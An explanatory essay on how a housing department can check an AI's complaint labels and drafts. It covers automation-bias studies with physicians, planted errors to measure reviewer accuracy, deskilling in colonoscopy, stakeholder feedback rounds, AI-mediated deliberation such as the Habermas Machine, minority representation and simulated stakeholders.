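Suppose the housing department's AI is wrong on 12% of complaints, and the department estimates its error rate from how often surveyors change its labels. If surveyors correct 60% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct labels, the AI will seem to be wrong on about 9% of complaints. If less careful surveyors correct 30% and wrongly change 1%, it will seem to be wrong on only about 4.5%. The AI therefore looks more accurate when reviewers check less carefully. The same problem affects the Consult evaluation, whose reviewers saw the themes already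 ticked. Their situation resembles that of Schroeder and colleagues' group with highlighted labels, where all five people agreed most often.

Agreement between reviewers rises for the same reason. If two surveyors see the AI's answer "windows kept shut" and both accept it, their kappa goes up even if neither has read the complaint.

The size of the effect may be different for the surveyors. The crowd-workers had no special knowledge of the subject, the labels were open to interpretation, and the GPT-4 version was from 2023. A second model, Llama 3.1, had a smaller effect on the majority's choices, with an overlap of 65%. Experts may resist suggestions better, and several experiments have tested this with doctors.

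### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

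*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the flawed-advice group lost nothing on the three cases where the advice was unaltered, it lost about 28 points on the altered ones. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, though they were free to ignore it.

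Some of the gap comes from missing the help of a right recommendation rather than being harmed by a wrong one. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and reached her usual standard would still score below one who had received a right recommendation, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two effects. The AI was also wrong in half of all cases, far more often than a hospital would accept. The trial is good evidence that training doesn't make people immune to wrong recommendations, but it can't show how often they would be misled in practice.

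An earlier experiment on mammograms found a much larger gap in accuracy between readers given right and wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions but still rated only 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. Part of this gap also reflects the help readers got from correct suggestions, because the figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading.

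The effect was much smaller in an experiment on cancer tissue. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice moved an expert from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert corrected a mistake after seeing correct advice. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was correct, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher.

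Time pressure left that 7% roughly unchanged, but the experts' mistakes seemed to become larger. These figures are descriptive because too few assessments remained for the planned statistical tests, so a small change in frequency could easily have gone unnoticed. The finding suggests that a department should look at how bad the errors are as well as how many there are. A surveyor in a hurry might confuse "fan broken" with "heating too low", which sends the wrong repairer, or miss that a child is coughing every night.

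Explaining the AI's advice often doesn't prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

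Sources can mislead reviewers in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and a physician's first answer was right, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's. The pattern is still a concern for the housing department, which asks for a source for every claim in a draft. A draft might claim that most tenants keep their windows shut and cite fifty complaints about closed windows, and the officer would have to read the complaints to learn that the windows were jammed.

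The effect can also be hard to find outside experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assistance with notes by those who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is encouraging, but a comparison of whole groups could miss a few patients whose doctors copied a wrong assessment. The specialists could also question the patient themselves, like a surveyor who visits the flat instead of only reading the complaint.

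### Judging before seeing the answer

The most obvious remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature of a system that makes people think before they accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs for reducing over-reliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with participants who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was mainly for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The AI was simulated, and the task was far removed from professional work.

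A later trial with doctors found no advantage in accuracy from deciding first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other 43 gave their own first and could then revise it. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point gap between the first two groups could be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

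These results fit the error formula. GPT-4 scored 87% on its own, well above the unaided doctors, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so a doctor who accepts more of its answers will usually score higher. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps most when the AI is often wrong, or when its errors are concentrated in cases that the reviewer handles well.

The AI can also anchor on the person's answer. In a sample of 58 of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Telling the AI to disregard the doctor's input did not always work. An officer who pastes her own problem statement into the prompt and asks for an independent one may therefore get a reworded version of her own. The department can easily keep the two drafts independent by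 having the AI write its draft before it receives hers, and hiding the AI's draft until she has finished.

Doctors who recorded a judgement first spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case, but this difference was not statistically significant. It rose to 92 seconds, and became significant, when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. Recording a judgement first also doesn't stop people from giving up a right answer later. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered before they saw the AI's answer, yet when the AI was wrong they abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers. To prevent this, the department could keep the surveyor's first label on record and send any case where the AI disagrees to a second surveyor, without telling him which label came from the AI.

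### Evidence, warnings and opposing arguments

Other remedies change what the reviewer sees. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed that the machine give evidence for and against each option the person is considering, instead of recommending an answer. For the complaint about the swollen window frame, the machine would list "no air in the bathroom" as evidence for "windows kept shut" and the frame as evidence for "window stuck", and the surveyor would have to decide between them herself.

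Miller's paper argues for this design but doesn't test it. The design removes the single answer that people anchor on, but it gives the reviewer more work on easy cases, where a recommendation would have been enough. The AI still chooses which evidence to show, and it may leave out the leak.

A different approach keeps the recommendation and adds a warning. The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

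This is one of the most practical remedies because the physician only has to glance at it. But the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect because people inserted them. If all the models tend to wrongly attribute the problem to tenants keeping windows closed, the light will be green when it should be red, and the surveyor may trust the wrong label even more.

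Some designs have the reviewer and the AI discuss the decision. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma and colleagues had people and an AI each give their views on the separate factors in a graduate admissions decision, discuss where they differed, and update their views. People relied on the AI more appropriately and made better decisions than with conventional AI explanations, though the evaluation was exploratory. Discussing every factor would take far too long for 10,000 complaints, but the method suits a problem statement much better. The officer and the AI could compare their views on who is affected, where the boundary lies and what causes the mould, and spend their time on the points where they differ.

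Everett and colleagues' system was similar. It listed the doctor's and the AI's diagnoses in one table, with evidence for and against each, and invited the doctor to discuss them. The trial didn't isolate the effect of that discussion, and 17 of the 70 doctors never took up the invitation. In about 10% of the cases where the doctor went first, the AI failed to display the table.

A language model can also generate arguments against the AI's recommendation. Chiang and colleagues tested this with groups in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). The language model challenged the AI's recommendation in some groups and the majority's opinion in others. The researchers found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, without substantially increasing their perceived workload.

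For the housing department's ventilation draft, a useful question from the critic would be why mould is worst in flats with broken fans. But a fluent critic may persuade the officer to reject a sound draft, which raises w. If the draft is already likely to be right, the department should probably use the critic only to produce questions that the officer can check against the repair log, and let her decide whether the draft is right.

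### Planted errors

None of these remedies measures how many errors the surveyors catch, but the department can do so by planting errors. An officer takes 40 complaints whose labels experts have already settled, gives each a wrong AI label, and mixes them into the normal queue. If a surveyor corrects 24 of the 40, her d is about 60%, with an interval from roughly 45% to 74%. To estimate w, the officer also mixes in settled complaints with their correct labels.

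The department can then take E from a blind sample and put all three numbers into the formula to see whether the review is worth having. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

The 40 planted errors take four hours of a surveyor's time, at six minutes each. The department has to remove them before any label takes effect, since a tenant could get the wrong remedy if one is left in. It should also tell staff that some errors are planted, but not which ones, because secret tests would damage trust. The planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones. If the officer plants "noise from neighbours" on a complaint about black mould, any surveyor will catch it, which shows little about whether she would notice that a jammed window had been labelled "windows kept shut".

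### Loss of skill

All these calculations treat the reviewer's ability as fixed, but years of working with AI might weaken it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software ran only on some days, and the researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

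Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors and different patients could both have lowered the rate. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a change in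 patients or workload would also explain why the rates with and without AI were both low. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply under the same title, distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which people practise part of a task less because a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this safe only if institutions preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. They therefore recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the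 image when AI was running, and suspect that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs well-designed trials. Later evidence is mixed. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, with 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. It reports that in examinations without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

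The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that in the Japanese study, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the group without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. It interprets this as a sign that the software draws attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The patients were matched but not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the interpretation is right, a reviewer's detection rate could hold steady while she misses more of the most important errors.

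Reading complaints is very different from watching video of a bowel, and a surveyor's knowledge of buildings may not fade in three months. She could still get out of the habit of looking for causes that the AI never suggests. The department can already monitor this with the blind audit of 300 confident labels, which takes about 30 hours and also gives her practice. If a second surveyor labels some of the same complaints and they resolve their disagreements, the department can track each surveyor's error rate. A rise from 5% to 9% over a year would be a good reason to give her more complaints without the AI's labels.

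## How stakeholder feedback and discussion bring in other views

A surveyor who judges a complaint without seeing the AI's label can still misread it. Suppose a tenant writes that she has "given up on the window". The AI and the surveyor both label this "windows kept shut", but she meant that she had given up asking the department to repair the window. A second surveyor could easily make the same mistake, but the tenant could correct it in a short phone call.

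Stakeholders also have local knowledge. A tenant may know that water comes through her bedroom wall only when rain blows in from the west, which would explain why an inspector who came on a dry day found nothing. And they know which outcome matters to them. The department might count closed complaints, while the tenant wants her daughter to sleep in her own room by Christmas.

Objections about outcomes can change a whole system. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the rules took account of time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a recipient could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm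 weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the change. Checking the old system's predictions would not have answered the critics' objections, because they were about the system's goals.

A stakeholder's word doesn't carry the same weight on every point. The tenant is the authority on what she meant. Her belief that the wall leaks is good evidence, but she could be mistaking condensation for a leak, so someone should still check. Her preferred outcome has to compete with those of other tenants and with the budget. (Whether she has a right to be heard even if her comments change nothing is a separate argument.)

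### One round of feedback

The housing department could run a round of feedback on its problem statement in five steps:

1. Show the draft to tenants, caretakers and repair staff, with the evidence for each sentence. Ask some of them for their own account first, so that the draft doesn't anchor everyone.
2. Collect objections in writing, by phone or in person. Ask what is wrong, what is missing and how the person knows.
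3. Revise the draft. The AI can propose new wording, but an officer decides on each objection and checks that the AI has changed nothing else.
4. Show what changed. Everyone who objected sees the old and new sentences side by side, with a reason if the officer rejected the objection.
5. Record what stays disputed, and who holds each view, in the statement itself.

The record of one round might look like this:

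| Draft | Objection | Revision | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants ventilate too little | Tenants: many windows and fans don't work | Many flats have broken fans or jammed windows | How much of the mould each cause explains |
| Mould appears from November to March | Caretaker: the top floor of one block leaks all year | Mould is worst in winter but lasts all year on that floor | Nothing |
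| Success means fewer complaints | Tenants: people stop complaining when nobody comes | Success means fewer flats with mould | Whether to treat children's bedrooms first |

An inspection could settle the dispute in the first row, but not the one in the last. If the officer leaves both disputes out of the text, the managers will assume that everyone agrees with it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists ways of representing diverse views without "collapsing them into false consensus" as a research priority for such systems.

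### Proposals that an AI rewrote

An AI can also help stakeholders put their views into words, but it may change what they say. *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues* (Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside, 2026) tested this in an online structured democratic dialogue in autumn 2023. In this method, participants answer a shared question, explain their answers, and then group the answers and map how they influence each other. In the early stages, participants may ask for clarification but may not judge each other's ideas.

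Eighteen participants, mostly experts in fields such as AI, ethics and policy, made 64 proposals for how humanity could protect itself from the possible harms of AI. Twelve of them each agreed to have GPT-4 rewrite the explanation of one of their proposals. GPT-4 was prompted to act as an AI expert and make the text more specific, measurable, assignable (clear about who should act) and relevant. The twelve could then use, edit or ignore the rewritten text.

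In two of the examples Laouris and colleagues print, the participants restored their own text that GPT-4 had left out. One of them also sorted the AI's sentences under headings and deleted its closing summary. In another example, the AI's version was well organised but again omitted the participant's explanation. The prompt hadn't told the model to keep the original text, so adding one sentence to it might have prevented much of this.

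The twelve participants then rated the results:

| Question | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Did the AI improve your explanation? | 5 "not at all" or "somewhat", 5 "a lot", 1 "significantly", 1 "enormously" |
| Did it make it more specific? | 6 "not at all", 5 "significantly" or "enormously" |
| Did it make it more measurable? | 11 gave high ratings |
| Did it make it easier to assign? | 11 gave high ratings |
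| How would you use such a tool? | 7 want organisers to run it and return a draft for approval, 5 want to use it themselves |

According to the abstract, the AI's changes made responses more specific, and the sceptical third of participants still endorsed AI revisions by the organisers. However, half of the participants saw no gain in specificity. Answers to the last question can't show that the sceptical participants endorsed AI revisions, because both options involved using AI. The lowest option on the rating scale was "not at all", so participants also couldn't report that the AI had made the text worse.

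A high score for measurability can also hide a change of meaning. Suppose a tenant proposes "mend the fans", and the AI rewrites this as "the repairs team will replace 90% of faulty fans by 31 March". The new version is easier to measure, but the tenant never chose 90%, and her fan might be among the other 10%.

Laouris and colleagues argue that such a tool can enable people of all backgrounds to act as experts. Their study can't confirm this, since most participants were already experts. They make a more promising suggestion for a future version, in which the AI would ask questions, such as who should carry out the proposal and by when, because people generally prefer being asked what they mean to being told. The tenant could then choose her own deadline.

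### Preferring the AI's words to one's own

In a later study, *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) found much stronger approval. They asked 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany what they wanted from a new program for writing code. Each participant wrote five requirements, 130 in all, in the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". GPT-4o then revised each requirement, using a prompt that included the participant's age, education and experience, and the participant compared the two versions.

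Participants usually rated the revision better at expressing what they intended, easier to read, clearer in its reasons and less ambiguous. Every participant's median rating was "equal" or better on all four measures. When the researchers analysed the 130 statements separately, the gain was smallest for intent (effect size 0.76, versus about 0.85 for the other three).

Participants knew that an AI had written the revisions, and compared them with sentences they had just written themselves. Some may have been too kind to the AI or too modest about their own writing. Mircea and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that they measured only perceived quality.

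A preference for the revision also doesn't prove that it was faithful. In 43% of cases, participants said the revision added something important they had not mentioned. Some of these additions were probably things they had wanted all along but forgotten to write down, while others may have been good ideas they adopted on reading them. A yes/no question asked straight afterwards can't distinguish the two. Open comments mentioned lost meaning or focus nine times, although 20 of the 26 people said no important detail had been lost.

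More experienced people seem better at catching errors. The ten more experienced participants reported factual or logical errors in 6 of their 50 revisions, while the other sixteen reported them in 1 of 80. The AI might have made more errors on the experienced group's requirements, but it seems more likely that the less experienced participants missed some. If so, less experienced people, who most need help with wording, are also the most likely to approve mistakes.

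In a stricter test, each author would list the points a revision must keep before seeing any revised version. An engineer who had read only the revised version would then explain what she would build, and the author would check her explanation against the list. The researchers could also have a person revise the same statements, and hide who wrote each version, to separate the AI's contribution from the benefit of any good editing.

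An outside expert can also lose the author's meaning. Mircea and colleagues describe an experiment by Hymel and Johnson in which a human expert and GPT-4 each turned 50 project ideas into requirements. The people who submitted the ideas rated GPT-4's versions as closer to what they wanted. A department shouldn't assume that a consultant will preserve a tenant's meaning better than an AI would, and the tenant should see the result in either case.

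### The Habermas Machine

Checking one person's statement with its author is fairly simple, but a problem statement has to work for a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator for this purpose at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. The process works as follows for a group of about five people:

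1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate group statements. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Repeating this produces several statements.
3. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
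4. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
5. The machine writes revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rank them again and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The participants never talk to each other directly.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they had training and could earn a generous bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. According to the paper's summary, outside judges also rated the machine's statements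 higher for fairness. But in the detailed results, the judges found them clearer and more informative, and saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

Critiques improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because it came later and they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a machine that hadn't received them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't, which is much better evidence that feedback helps than a before-and-after comparison.

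Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share in full agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups moved similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically.

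The results held up in an online citizens' assembly, where 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. There was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

But the machine doesn't check facts, and the assembly had no expert witnesses. If five housing managers all believe that tenants keep their windows shut, the machine will write a clear statement saying so. The managers would genuinely agree with it, even though it leaves out the broken fans.

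### How minority views fared

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the machine's statements gave to the minority in each group. They used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and from these calculated the text's position between "disagree" and "agree". They then estimated the weight w in

statement = (1 − w) × majority + w × minority

where each word stands for the position of that side's text. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the minority's average 0.2, this moves the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58.

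So the critiques gave dissenters more influence over the text than their numbers alone would have. But participants' own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, than towards the minority, which grew in 20% to 26%. The weight also measures only where a text lies between two sides, so a statement could score 0.58 by sounding lukewarm about ventilation, without mentioning the leak that the one dissenting tenant wrote about.

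Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that this influence holds only on average. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, favours majorities. If a slight majority prefers one statement to every other, that statement wins, however much the rest dislike it. In their example, voters choose among 99 neutral statements, which they see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

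They propose that every group should have veto power in proportion to its size. A group T among n people can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it:

share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here |T| is the size of the group. The small allowance ε makes blocking slightly harder, because no one can consider every possible statement. Suppose ten people consider 20 statements and ε is zero. Three tenants with leaks make up 30% of the group, so they can block any statement that they all rank below at least 15 others. One tenant alone can block only her last choice. The three tenants are guaranteed this power in every discussion, provided they agree with each other. How well this protects them also depends on which statements the AI generates. If 18 of the 20 blame the tenants, the three can't block them all.

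Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a minority could have blocked by a wide margin. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually did well, but they did much worse when the model was poorly matched to the population.

### Other objections and the problem of scale

Some critics doubt that agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. The paper concludes that endorsement alone is a poor measure, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system has represented their contributions. Tenants could do this with the housing department's table of changes, but not with just a final statement, even if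 80% of them endorsed it.

One alternative is to produce several statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes a statement, sets aside the people who support it most, and writes the next one for those who remain. With 20 people and four statements, each statement would represent five people. If five tenants blame leaks, they could get their own statement instead of a brief mention in a shared one. The managers would then have four accounts of the problem and would still have to decide what to do.

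The same work points out that the Habermas Machine predicts people's preferences instead of asking for them. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues accept that these predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to explain their views or who don't write in standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. People could also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way, and the system is built on the assumption that they won't.

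The experiments used small groups, and the researchers warn that statements for much larger ones might become short and bland. They propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, then finding common ground at each table, among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But this process could easily lose the views of a minority spread across the tables. Suppose 100 residents have leaks and one sits at each table. If every group leaves out its lone dissenter's point, the leaks disappear from the statements in the first round. If the same 100 people sat together, ten groups would report leaks. The organisers should keep a list of the points that each group left out.

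AI summaries of large consultations can underrepresent people who think their view differs from most people's. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5, summarized public opinions on ten questions. For two of the questions, 1,000 people also said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Those who thought it did were represented less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariff policy and about 0.02 for how AI changes life. When the researchers split people at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

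The scores came from a model trained on human ratings that agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48), so the small gaps are less certain than they look. Still, the researchers found similar gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 for a different minority, people whose opinions their software identified as unusual. The two minorities hardly overlapped. Some people felt alone in views that were actually common, and others held rare views without realising it. An officer checking a summary of tenants' comments should look for both groups by asking tenants whether they recognise their concerns in it and by reading the comments that resemble no others.

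### When people disagree about a label

Discussion can improve labels too. When surveyors adjudicate their differences, they should compare their reasons and then choose their final labels privately, so that a junior surveyor doesn't give in to a senior one. If they still disagree, the department can keep both labels instead of asking another judge.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann and colleagues studied which disagreements people can resolve. They had crowd-workers discuss their labels on two kinds of text classification, one fairly objective and one subjective. Discussion made answers more accurate but didn't settle every case. Whether a case was settled depended on how much people disagreed at first and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

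For the housing complaints, the reason for a disagreement suggests what to do about it:

| Why two reviewers disagree | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One missed something | She overlooked "the frame has swollen" | Point to the sentence |
| They have different facts | Only one has seen the repair log | Share the log |
| The rule is unclear | Does a burst pipe count as damp? | Amend the codebook and relabel similar cases |
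| The text is ambiguous | "I've given up on the window" | Ask the tenant, or record both readings |
| They weigh outcomes differently | Is mould in a spare room urgent? | Keep both labels, or have the managers set a policy |

More discussion would probably not help with the last row, because reviewers can fully understand each other and still disagree. One may think any mould is urgent because it spreads, while another wants to save the repair crew for families with small children.

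A majority vote hides disagreement. If five people split three to two on whether a complaint is urgent, the vote stores the same label as if all five had agreed. An AI trained on such labels doesn't learn that people disagreed about the complaint, and an evaluation will mark the AI wrong if it gives the label that two of the five chose. Storing all five labels takes almost no extra work, avoids both problems, and lets the department send complaints with a close split to a person.

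*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) describes a system that predicts how each individual labeller would label a new item. The user chooses which groups should be on a jury and in what proportion, and the system predicts the jury's verdict. A moderator judging toxic comments online, for example, might give more seats to women and Black people, who are often the targets. In the evaluation, practitioners chose diverse juries that changed 14% of the classifications.

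Who votes can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose eight of every ten people who label housing complaints are surveyors and two are tenants. If a quarter of surveyors and five-sixths of tenants would call a certain complaint urgent, about 37% of the labels are "urgent", and a majority vote classifies the complaint as routine. Suppose instead that a jury of six tenants, four surveyors and two nurses decides. If five tenants, one surveyor and both nurses call the complaint urgent, the verdict is urgent by eight to four.

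Stating the jury's composition shows whose judgement counts, but someone still has to choose it. A manager who wants fewer urgent cases could fill the jury with surveyors, so the department should publish the composition and the reasons for it. The jurors' judgements are also only a model's predictions, and a model trained on few labels from nurses will predict nurses' judgements badly, however many seats they get.

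### Who is absent and who dominates

All these methods depend on who takes part. The 1,200 damp complaints leave out tenants who had damp but didn't complain, and the feedback round may draw responses from even fewer people, because objecting to an official document takes time and confidence. People over 65 were underrepresented in the Habermas Machine's training data.

The department can compare respondents with its list of tenants. Suppose 30% of tenants in the affected blocks are over 65, but only 10% of respondents are. When it adds up answers to a survey question, it can count each older respondent three times (30/10) and each younger one about 0.78 times (70/90). This weighting corrects the totals if the older people who answered resemble those who didn't, but it can't add an objection that nobody raised. If none of the older respondents mentions that she can't reach the window catch,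 the department will have to visit some tenants at home to find out.

A few people can dominate a meeting. The first confident speaker pulls the others toward their view, and a tenant may hesitate to contradict the manager who decides on her repairs. It helps to have everyone write down their views before the discussion and to let people object anonymously. The Habermas Machine similarly keeps its participants apart.

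However, people who never meet have less chance to build trust, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Meeting in person may matter a lot in the housing dispute, where tenants say they reported leaks and nobody came. A repairs manager who has to hear that in person might learn more than from a fair summary, and the tenants might be more willing to believe his promises. The department could collect written objections first and then hold a meeting about the points still in dispute.

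### Simulated stakeholders

Since real people are hard to reach, the department could prompt a model to play a retired tenant on the fourth floor, a single father and a repairs manager, and have them debate the draft. *Habermolt* (2026) argues for delegating deliberation to AI representatives because participants' attention is now the main limit, as people must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops.

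*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated people match real ones. Six recent models answered eight policy questions from national surveys as 640 invented South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The models' answers differed from the real survey answers by 23 to 31 percentage points on average.

The simulated answers also varied far too little. With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, all 640 simulated people chose the same side on one question about work and family, compared with 61% of real respondents. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same two options almost half the time, while real people matched in this way did so in at most 8% of cases. A group of simulated tenants could therefore easily leave out a tenant with an unusual problem.

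The model also predicted differences between groups poorly. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons, about what guessing would give. With no profile, GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 points off on average. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced this to 30, but a full life story left it at 31. The models ran with their reasoning switched off, so they might do somewhat better with it on.

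In the simulated debates by Jang and colleagues, agents in groups of six responded to each other's arguments, and 35% to 50% of them changed sides within three rounds. The researchers then repeated the debates with each agent seeing only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place, so most of the movement didn't depend on hearing anyone else. A one-line reminder of their starting position sharply reduced how often agents changed sides. If simulated tenants and managers come to agree on the ventilation draft, the department shouldn't take this as a sign that real ones would.

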